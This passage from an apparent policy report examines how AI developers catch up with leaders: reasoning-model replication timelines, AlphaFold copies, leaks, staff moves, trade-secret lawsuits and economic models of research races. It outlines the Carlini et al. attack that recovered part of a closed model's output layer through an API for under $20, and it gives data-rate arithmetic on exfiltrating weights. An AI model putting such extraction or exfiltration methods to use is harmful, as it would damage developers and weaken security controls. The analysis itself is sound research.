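DeepSeek had a comparable model online ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* notes that users could watch the model's reasoning as it worked, which OpenAI did not allow. A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged it stronger than o1-preview at mathematics, similar at coding and weaker elsewhere. Several other reasoning models followed.

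| Date | Release | Days after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI: o1-preview | 0 |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek: R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| Late November 2024 | Alibaba: QwQ-32B-Preview | About 77 |
| December 5, 2024 | OpenAI: full version of o1 | 84 |
| December 19, 2024 | Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek: R1, with weights and paper; Moonshot: paper on Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
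| February 24, 2025 | Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

DeepSeek's researchers say they worked out the main ideas themselves, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits the individuals responsible. Junxiao Song proposed the learning algorithm, GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. GRPO omits the second model, often about as large as the first, that the usual algorithm trains to predict rewards. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding only the final answer leads a model to develop long reasoning by itself. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so at least that part of the method did not depend on the announcement.

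OpenAI researchers suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure this was true, but he said other labs' replications suggest that DeepSeek's training method works well enough without such examples. That is some reason to believe DeepSeek didn't use OpenAI's outputs.

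It is unclear how much the announcement sped up DeepSeek. Reports about a reasoning project at OpenAI, first under the name Q\*, had circulated since November 2023, so rivals may have started looking for the method well before September. DeepSeek and Moonshot presented their models within hours of each other, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. They could have independently discovered the method at about the same time, but both had also had the same four months to study o1.

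Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the direction had looked promising but the path "was never clear". After OpenAI announced o1, other developers knew that the direction was right. They still had to work out the method, but ten weeks was enough, partly because the training took less than two weeks.

Some rivals may have succeeded much sooner than their releases suggest. Epoch AI's essay reports hearsay that Anthropic had rebuilt the technique about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had the know-how five months before it released a reasoning model. This would fit Nathan Lambert's guess in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* that Anthropic takes longer than other developers to release its models, sometimes months. However, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which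 would make the real lags behind OpenAI longer than the table shows.

### AlphaFold 2

A similar reconstruction happened in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international competition in late 2020. A University of Washington team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with a system called RoseTTAFold.

According to Epoch AI, the RoseTTAFold team knew only the outline of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 design, not the detailed architecture, loss functions or training tricks. They knew that the model went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a structure, and that it used attention (a technique for weighing the relevant parts of the input) and a component that handles rotations in space consistently. DeepMind published the details on July 15, 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

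RoseTTAFold, the copy, was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with about 90%. Training RoseTTAFold also took only about half as much computing power. The University of Washington laboratory that built it was already experienced, having finished second to DeepMind in the protein-structure prediction competition.

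The cases of GPT-3, o1 and AlphaFold 2 suggest that a follower's resources matter more than how much the leader discloses. Training GPT-3 took roughly 200 times as much computation as training RoseTTAFold, and few organisations could pay for that in 2020, even if they understood the paper. When OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek already had a strong base model and needed only a new way to train it further. Developers with strong coding models were in a similar position when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

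### What outsiders can infer from a finished model

Even a secretive developer reveals something about its methods when it publishes test results. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 92.8% on graduate-level physics questions, up from 59.5% for its earlier model GPT-4o. In biology the score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. Human raters strongly preferred the preview version of o1 for mathematics and coding but not for some writing tasks. A rival could reasonably guess from this pattern that OpenAI had trained the model on problems with checkable answers and had improved its reasoning more than its knowledge.

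Clues can also mislead. In 2023 OpenAI published research on rewarding individual reasoning steps, and its o1 announcement mentioned a learned scoring function that picked the best of 1,000 answers. A rival might have concluded that step-by-step scoring explained o1's performance. DeepSeek tried step-by-step scoring and abandoned it.

A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, can show which dangerous tasks the model completed and under what conditions. This gives other developers a target, but the card usually reveals little about which training data or rewards produced the ability.

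The speed at which a model writes gives a clue to its size. To produce one token, the hardware has to read from memory every parameter that the model uses for that token. If the hardware reads $M$ bytes a second, each parameter takes up $b$ bytes and the model writes $v$ tokens a second for a user, then the number of active parameters $N$ is limited to

$$N \le \frac{M}{b\,v}.$$

Eight chips that each read 3.35 trillion bytes a second can together read 26.8 trillion. If a model on such a machine writes 100 tokens a second and stores each parameter in one byte, it uses at most 268 billion parameters per token.

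But an outsider has to guess the number of chips, and developers have ways around the limit. For example, a small model can draft several tokens that the large model checks in one pass. If the large model accepts three drafted tokens per check on average, it could be three times the size the formula allows. Speed works better for comparing models from the same company. Epoch AI used such a comparison to estimate the size of OpenAI's mini models.

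Prices are less informative, because outsiders don't know the developer's profit margin. Bills can be more useful. OpenAI charged customers for o1's hidden reasoning and reported the number of reasoning tokens, so a rival could see how long the model reasoned about each problem without seeing the reasoning.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted part of a closed model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of $h$ numbers, $g$, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

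$$\ell = W g,$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row per token. There may be 100,000 scores, but they depend on only $h$ numbers. The researchers reconstructed many full sets of scores through OpenAI's programming interface and calculated how many of them were mathematically independent, which gave them $h$. For less than $20, they recovered $W$, up to a change of coordinates, for two of OpenAI's older models. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

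These methods reveal a model's size and parts of its structure, which a follower can use to estimate the cost of a comparable model. They don't reveal the training problems, the rewards, the failed experiments or the leader's private tests. Interconnects observes that Chinese developers catch up on the main public benchmarks first because they lack the internal benchmarks that leading companies use for common user behaviour.

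### How far leading developers have cut publication

In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about their language models. OpenAI did so in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, architecture, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI and required more staff to approve publications. The average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used different criteria and a different set of companies, so the real change could be larger or smaller.

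By 2026, some developers were also becoming less willing to release weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued for open models in July 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI described reports that Meta's next model would be closed, although the company planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba, which had kept its best models closed since mid-2024, showed signs of moving the same way. But R1's success had led other Chinese companies to become more open, including Baidu, which released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model.

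Techniques that are already public remain available even if the leaders publish less. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. A follower can learn the technique from DeepSeek's and ByteDance's papers without anything from OpenAI. The leaders can learn from those papers too, which reduces any advantage to followers.

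Secrecy seems to protect the newest methods to some extent. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. The two companies could skip many of these experiments if they knew exactly what worked for the leaders. But a six-month embargo on publishing methods may add little protection when open-weight developers are only about six months behind, because they might work out a method before the leader publishes it.

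### Leaked recipes, leaked code and stolen weights

A developer that learns a technique from a leak still has to build the system. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and it didn't link the breach to any rival's model. In July 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it described as the model's architecture and training costs. OpenAI never confirmed the figures, and another developer would still have needed thousands of chips to use them.

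Leaked code can save other developers engineering work even if the model itself doesn't leak. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, a program that lets Claude edit files and run commands on a user's computer. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, a packaging error caused the leak, which exposed internal plans.

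The code did not include Claude's weights or training method. It would mainly help a rival with elicitation, since it showed how Anthropic instructs the model and which tools Anthropic gives it. This could be valuable, given how much Semgrep's test results depended on such software. But OpenAI and Google had already published the source code of their command-line coding tools in 2025, so followers had similar programs to study. The OECD entry lists no rival that gained from the leak.

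Suppliers that work for several developers can leak secrets from all of them at once. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, which prepares training data, had left confidential documents about projects for Meta, Google and xAI open to anyone with the link. In March 2026, Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade training data for leading developers, confirmed a breach that came through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

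Such files can show which tasks a developer trains on and how it wants answers graded. This information may now be more useful than the learning algorithm, because good algorithms are public, while developers often keep good training tasks private. It is hard to tell whether any rival benefited from either incident, since a developer that used such material would have good reason to hide it.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities without having to train it. They need suitable chips and software to run the model, and they can remove its safeguards or use its full token probabilities to train other models. They don't learn from the weights how to build the next version, so the leading developer can still move ahead again.

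Two well-known weight leaks came from people with authorised access. Meta gave researchers its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. Hobbyists were soon running the model on laptops. Leading developers had little to gain from the leak, because they already had better models. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. A developer that gives partners access to a dangerous model can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on servers it controls.

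The size of the weights also makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills a terabyte, while 500,000 lines of code at 40 characters per line take up 20 megabytes. If a developer limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief could copy the code in a little over three minutes but would need about 116 days to copy the weights. Anthropic began using limits of this kind in May 2025. These limits do almost nothing to protect a recipe, because it is short enough to send in an email or for a departing employee to remember.

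### What a trigger event adds

Most of the techniques another developer would need to match Mythos Preview were public before April 2026. DeepSeek had published a working recipe for reinforcement learning, and public collections of software flaws provided practice material. The announcement of Mythos Preview gave other developers a stronger reason to combine them.

Anthropic also gave an important hint about its method when it said that the model's hacking ability was a side effect of better coding. If that is right, a follower can develop the same ability by continuing to improve its coding models, without searching for a special technique. The hint probably made little difference to developers that were already putting most of their effort into coding.

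Reconstructing a method takes time even when the follower has a suitable base model. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. Sixty-nine days after the Mythos announcement is mid-June 2026, so a new model that copied Anthropic's training methods would be unlikely to appear much before then. A follower that copied only prompts or tools could benefit within days.

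By announcing a powerful model and withholding it, Anthropic made the weights more valuable to anyone who could not buy access. An attempt to steal them could take months to prepare and would probably fail, but a successful one would give the thief the full capability at once. The announcement therefore adds a small chance of a very short lag before someone else has the capability, which a forecast based only on training times would miss.

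Leading developers publish some technical details to warn people, as with the examples that Aisle used to test smaller models. Published benchmarks can also help other developers. ExploitBench, for example, shows exactly which attacks a leading model can carry out, and a developer can build similar exercises and check automatically whether its own model succeeds. Z.ai's capture-the-flag challenges were exercises of this kind, although the company could have thought of them without any warning from Anthropic.

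### Openness and the needs of defenders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the risks of sharing too much in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, but he worried about the period when developers are close to very advanced AI. If they share source code, scientific results and perhaps news of their capabilities then, the competition becomes tighter, and a leader may lose its lead if it takes any precaution that slows it down.

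A developer with a six-month lead can spend four months on safety work and remain first. If publication has cut its lead to three months, a rival overtakes it during that work. Bostrom still considered openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good in both the short and long term.

Security researchers reply, with good reason, that defenders need technical detail. When someone finds a software flaw, they usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details once a repair is available. Users then know why they should install the repair, and other researchers learn to look for similar flaws. Tunstall similarly argues that if AI developers don't share how they built a system, outsiders will find it very hard to judge whether it is dangerous.

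Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) against applying the lessons of software security directly to AI. A software maker can often fix a flaw quickly, but many harmful uses of AI have no such fix. Models that can hack software fall somewhere in between, because defenders can fix each flaw a model finds but can't stop other people from building models that find more.

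Defenders and followers need somewhat different information, so a compromise is possible. A company that maintains a browser needs to know about the flaw and the attack that exploits it, but not how Anthropic designed the rewards in training. Anthropic took roughly this approach in April 2026, when it gave partners access to the model and published examples but not its training method. Deciding whether to publish examples is harder, because they help both groups.

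Cottier's estimates also suggest that Bostrom's concern applies more to publishing results than to publishing code. Open training code would have saved Meta about two weeks, which would hardly affect a six-month lead. The leading rivals gained more from learning that GPT-3 worked, and OpenAI could not have kept that secret while selling access to the model.

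## Staff moving between developers

A researcher who changes employers can supply what a paper leaves out. The team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had DeepSeek's paper but still needed up to two months to match its results. Someone who had worked on R1 could probably have told them in an afternoon which settings to change.

### What a researcher carries

The sociologist Harry Collins gave the classic example of tacit knowledge in *The TEA Set* (1974). He followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found none that had succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

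Training a large model requires similar experience. When Meta trained OPT-175B, which it built to match GPT-3, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Engineers with this experience know which warning signs they can ignore, when to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, and which settings work in a small test but make a large run unstable. Meta published its engineers' logbook, but few developers publish theirs.

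A new hire's knowledge of what failed may be even more useful than knowledge of what worked. Suppose a developer trying to reproduce a capability has ten plausible training methods, only one of which works, and each takes two weeks to test. Testing them one at a time in random order takes 11 weeks on average. A new hire who can rule out six that fail cuts the average to five weeks. If the developer has enough chips to test all ten at once, the new hire would save it computing power instead of time.

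A researcher who changes employers also knows what order to do the work in. DeepSeek alternated supervised training and reinforcement learning when it made R1, and a developer that got the order wrong might waste weeks without learning why. Some of this knowledge loses its value after the move, because settings that suit one company's chips, data and software may not suit another's.

### What studies of job changes have measured

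The largest study of AI staff who change jobs looks at companies in general. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and picked out about 1.2 million people whose job titles or descriptions mentioned AI skills. They traced these people's moves from almost 16,000 firms to 2,189 listed companies. For each hiring company they calculated

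$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI staff at firm } i}{\text{all staff at firm } i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the company's AI hires over the past five years that came from firm $i$. A company that got half of these hires from a firm where 4% of staff work on AI, and half from one where 1% do, has a pool of 2.5%.

Companies with larger pools sold slightly more than others in the same industry with similar staff, capital and materials. Sales were about 0.35% higher when the pool was twice as large. Earlier studies of general IT staff had found an effect four to six times as large, but IT staff made up about 2% of employees and AI staff only about 0.2%. After adjusting for this difference, Wang and colleagues describe the AI effect as two to three times larger than the IT effect, though the rounded figures in their paper give a ratio of 1.7 to 2.5.

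The benefit came mainly from hires whose previous employers ran many experiments or had a flat hierarchy. Leading AI developers seem to fit this description, so people hired from them may bring more benefit than the average hire in the study. But Wang and colleagues measured flatness as employees per level of hierarchy and counted at most 12 levels. Very large firms will therefore tend to count as flat, so the result may partly reflect size.

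Well-run companies may also be better at hiring from the right places. To account for this, the researchers used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. These clauses affect who can move but should not affect how well the hiring company is run. The results pointed in the same direction.

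In *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, Hobler (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to find the year each company first employed somebody in AI. In that year, the company's relative chance of hiring from firms that already used AI rose by about 15%, and the increase later peaked at around 25%. The increase came first from senior staff, and junior hiring rose clearly only after about four years. This suggests that the companies first wanted people who had already put AI to use.

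Hobler also built a mathematical model in which firms and workers learn from each other. When it is fitted to American data, about 95% of adoption happens through outside hiring, and the technology takes 12 years to spread to half the economy. With European-style labour markets, where people change jobs less often, the spread takes two-thirds longer. The model partly assumes its conclusion, because each firm in it has at most one employee and can't adopt the technology without an employee.

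Older studies used patents to track what companies learned from the people they hired. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu followed engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. The new employers were more likely to draw on an engineer's earlier patents when the engineer's expertise was far from their own. In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal found that companies cited an inventor's earlier patents about three times as often after hiring the inventor. Almost half of the increase came from the inventor's own later work, so the total overstates how much colleagues learned.

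None of these studies measures how a single frontier capability passes from one developer to another. Many things affect sales, and they do so over years. In Hobler's data, a company counts as having adopted AI once it employs one person whose job description mentions AI. Both recent studies cover only publicly traded hiring companies, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. Leading developers also keep many of their training methods out of patents. The studies make it likely that experienced people speed up the spread of a technology, but nobody can use the results to calculate how many weeks such people would save a developer building a model like Mythos Preview.

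### Movement among the leading developers

The leading developers recruited heavily from one another in 2025 and 2026. In the summer of 2025, Meta began hiring for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, OODA Loop reports. Some packages were reportedly worth $200 million to $500 million. In June 2026, Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

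Staff who return to a former employer bring back what they learned in the meantime. In January 2026, three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, a company started by OpenAI's former technology chief, returned to OpenAI. Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in the summer, and within days there were reports that she too was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

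Two sets of figures show how well each developer keeps and attracts staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published two-year retention rates for people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The British company Zeki Data counted arrivals and departures among research and advanced-engineering staff, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

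| Developer | Share still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies from public information, so it may have missed some. DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, before it fell. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's stricter publication policy made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish, which may be one reason for the fall. If so, a developer that stops its methods from spreading through papers may cause more of them to spread through departing staff.

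Even good retention leaves this channel wide open. Suppose that 30 people at DeepMind know how to train a new capability, and that each is as likely to leave as SignalFire's figure implies. The chance that at least one of them leaves within three months is

$$1 - 0.78^{\,30\times 3/24} \approx 61\%.$$

Zeki found that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. On that basis, there is about a 43% chance that at least one of the 30 joins one of those companies within three months. Staff would therefore take know-how to other developers quite often, even if DeepMind announced nothing.

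Fewer people seem to move from American to Chinese developers. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and guesses that pay is part of the reason. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Some senior people have still gone to China. Yonghui Wu left Google in early 2025 to lead research in ByteDance's AI division, and in December 2025 Tencent made Shunyu Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. One experienced research leader may bring more than many junior hires. But Z.ai, not ByteDance or Tencent, developed the open-weight model closest to Mythos Preview.

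### Skills, secrets and the courts

Employees may take their general skill and experience to a competitor, but not trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Knowing how to rescue a failing training run is a skill, while a file containing the exact rewards used for a particular model is probably a trade secret. American law can also protect the results of failed experiments, but a researcher who avoids a failed approach in a new job leaves almost no evidence of having used those results.

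California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their rivals are based, makes it especially easy to change jobs. Its courts don't enforce non-compete clauses, and they reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which in some other states lets a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a company suing in California has to show that its rival actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

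Elon Musk's company xAI failed to meet that standard against OpenAI. In summer 2025, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI, and xAI claimed that two of them had taken source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did before joining OpenAI, not what OpenAI did. She permanently dismissed an amended version on June 15. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking new hires about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

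xAI did better against one of the engineers, Xuechen Li. A court barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had its confidential files, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. This weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because Li never worked there and so could not have put the files to use for the company.

Other cases concern hardware. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over alleged secrets about consumer devices. OpenAI countersued on November 27 and said 400 Apple employees had joined it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Such cases may deter people from copying files, but they do little to stop researchers from using what they remember.

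Employers outside California can delay a move for much longer. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had non-compete clauses of six months, and some senior researchers a year, during which Google kept paying them. Chinese law allows such clauses for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. The best closed models have led open-weight ones by about six months, so much of what a researcher in Britain knows could be out of date by the time they join a rival.

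### Looking for a capability that followed a hire

The clearest link between a departure and a later capability comes from the self-driving car developer WeRide. It accused its former chief executive and a former hardware manager of copying its code for a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently that quickly, and in 2019 a judge accepted the testimony as evidence of misuse. However, the case was about allegedly stolen code, so it shows little about what departing staff can reproduce from memory.

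The same argument would be harder to make about language models. Beck Reed Riden points out that AI companies constantly release models with new capabilities, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a sudden improvement came from stolen information or from the company's own research. The developers themselves can't fully explain how their models work, which makes it hard to trace an ability to one idea or file.

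Anthropic is an early example of people taking know-how from one language-model developer to a new one. Its founders came from OpenAI around the end of 2020, and one of them, Tom Brown, was lead author on the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic described a 52-billion-parameter model in December 2021. But four months earlier, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, whose founders had not worked on GPT-3, had released a model more than three times that size. Experience surely helped Anthropic, but a capable team could build a large model without having worked on GPT-3.

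Mistral's three founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had helped build Meta's LLaMA model. They set up the company in April 2023 and five months later released a small model that beat a Meta model almost twice its size on most benchmarks. Because Meta had published its method, we can't tell how much of this speed came from knowledge the founders brought from their old jobs.

Meta's hiring drive is the largest attempt to catch up by recruiting, and it took a long time to produce results even though Meta had plenty of chips and could afford to hire almost anyone. On April 7, 2026, about nine months after the drive, Epoch AI wrote that Meta's next generation of models was still unreleased and that it remained to be seen what the new unit would achieve.

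These examples suggest that experienced people can save a developer months, but none of them shows that a particular hire gave a frontier developer a capability it would otherwise have lacked, let alone a dangerous one.

### How soon a hire could make a difference

A follower that starts recruiting on the day of an announcement would need at least about four months to release a stronger model with the new hires' help. The table shows how long each step takes, and the total, for a fast case in California and a slower one in Britain.

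| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Leaving the old job and starting the new one | 3 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Trying out the method | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Training and testing | 8 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Total | 18 weeks | 59 weeks |

Some of these figures are based on real cases. Sharma's *OpenAI Draws Founders Back as Murati Lab Struggles to Hold Talent* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the return of the three Thinking Machines founders had been in preparation for several weeks. The SF Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) reports that Li resigned from xAI on July 28, 2025 and was due to start at OpenAI on August 19, just over three weeks later. The fast case assumes further training of an existing model, which took Z.ai about two months. The slow case allows for a six-month non-compete clause, a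 new three-month training run and a month of testing. The times for trying out the method are guesses.

Counting from April 7, 2026, the fast case ends in mid-August 2026 and the slow case in late May 2027. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 both came out before August, so recruitment prompted by the announcement is an unlikely cause. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, only just fits the fast case, and Z.ai would have had to persuade someone to join a Chinese company within weeks.

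A follower can learn how a capability was developed before a new employee starts. A candidate might mention in an interview that a model's skill came mostly from one kind of coding exercise, and researchers at different companies also talk socially. A follower that got such a hint in the first week would not have to wait for recruitment and a notice period, which would shorten the fast case to about three months. A hire who knew how to get more out of existing models with better prompts and tools could also help within days of starting, or about seven weeks after the announcement.

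Someone who accepted a job at another developer before the announcement could produce results even sooner, but the announcement would not be the reason they moved.

### Who gets the offers

A public success shows rivals whom to hire. In June 2025, nine months after OpenAI announced o1, Zuckerberg introduced his new unit to Meta's staff and listed the recruits along with the models they had helped create, including several of OpenAI's reasoning models. Meta's offers may have helped it catch up, but they came too late to explain how DeepSeek and Google had followed OpenAI so quickly.

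The AlphaFold team also broke up slowly. By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind, Nolan reports, but Jumper stayed for more than five years after the system won its competition. DeepMind had moved most of the authors to other projects in the year before July 2026, which may have given some a reason to leave. Offers from competitors were probably only part of the cause.

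A developer's success also gives its staff reasons to stay. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic own shares that could become much more valuable when the companies go public, and news of a breakthrough can raise the shares' expected value. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 and said that employees were staying anyway.

Researchers were also moving to Anthropic before it became the leader in hacking ability. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. In the year to August 2026, Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, taking 25% of them. If the Mythos announcement made Anthropic more attractive to researchers, it may have helped Anthropic learn from its rivals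 as well as helping them learn from Anthropic.

Know-how can still spread from a company that gains far more staff than it loses. When one researcher leaves Anthropic, a competitor can learn something new even if Anthropic has just hired 22 others. The most useful figure would be the number of people who worked on Mythos Preview and then joined a competitor after April 7, but yearly totals for whole companies don't show this.

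A halt that applied only to the leader could send more researchers to its competitors. Several people told Nolan that DeepMind's shift from open-ended research to products had made it less attractive to researchers. A ban on training stronger models could frustrate the leader's researchers in the same way, while competitors could still offer them the work they wanted to do. In the fast case, the first models to benefit from these moves would appear about four months into the halt.

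## Learning that the capability is possible

Even without hiring anyone from the leading developer, other developers can learn from its announcement that a capability is achievable, roughly how to achieve it, and that it is worth having. Anthropic revealed all three to rivals when it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores, which was evidence that the capability was achievable.

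Anthropic also described how it had searched for software flaws. According to *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort's essay for the security company Aisle, the model ranked files by how exposed they were to attack, looked for flaws in them, and tested suspected flaws in an isolated environment with a tool that detects crashes. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the repair effort and kept the model off the market, so rivals could see how important it considered the result.

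In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses "idea hazard" for the risk that a general idea is enough for a skilled person to work out the details. He adds that merely showing that something, such as a nuclear bomb, is possible can make others more likely to copy it. He uses "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing attention to a potent idea that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so pointing out an effective one saves an attacker a long search.

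The history of nuclear physics shows how much researchers can work out from a general idea. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that only two physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the six years before 1939. After the world learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week.

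### When one success brings in the others

Economists have modelled how people respond when someone else proves that a risky project works. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models players who divide their effort between two options. The safe option gives a known return. The risky option is either good, giving rewards at random times, or worthless, and it is the same for every player. Each player sees what the others try and whether it works, much as oil companies can watch each other drill at an unexplored site.

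While nobody succeeds, the players become less confident. If they start with a probability $p_0$ that the risky option is good, then after $t$ months without a success the probability is

$$p_t=\frac{p_0\,e^{-K\lambda t}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{-K\lambda t}},$$

where $K$ is the players' combined effort and $\lambda$ is the monthly success rate of one player working full time on a good option. The first success proves that the option is good, and all the players move to it.

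A player working alone gives up when the probability falls to

$$p^*=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+1)(g-s)+\mu s}.$$

Here $s$ is the safe return, $g$ is the average return from a good risky option, and $\mu$ is the player's monthly discount rate divided by $\lambda$. Suppose a developer thinks a capability has a 50% chance of being achievable and that, if it is, full-time work would succeed at a rate of 5% a month. The developer discounts future returns by 1% a month and expects success to pay one and a half times the safe return. It would give up once it thought the chance had fallen to 25%, after about 22 months of full-time work without success. If a rival then succeeded, it would resume full-time work.

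The announcement therefore matters most to developers that had given up or never started. A developer that already has all its staff working on the capability can't assign more. Keller and colleagues also find that players experiment too little before the first success, because each would rather learn from the others' experiments. Some followers may have been waiting for this reason and could respond quickly.

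In this model, one player's success takes nothing away from the others. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) instead considers firms that are racing each other and don't know how hard the project is. A rival's progress puts a firm further behind, but it also suggests that the project is easier than the firm had thought.

A simplified example shows which effect is larger. Suppose a developer would earn 100 by being the first to build a capability, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is achievable. Ignoring the chance that somebody beats it, the developer's expected reward is 60. If a rival then succeeds, the developer knows that the capability is achievable but can only come second. The rival's success encourages the developer if second place is worth more than 60, and discourages it if second place is worth less. An AI developer that comes second can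 still sell its model, so a rival's success should usually encourage it, unless it was already almost certain of success.

Choi suggests that his model may also explain why firms sometimes shelve inventions. One possible reason is that using an invention would show rivals that it works.

In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), Malueg and Tsutsui model a research race and find that firms grow pessimistic when they don't succeed, spend less on research and may leave the race. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), Doraszelski models firms that build up knowledge as they work, and finds that under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

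### Money or a narrower search

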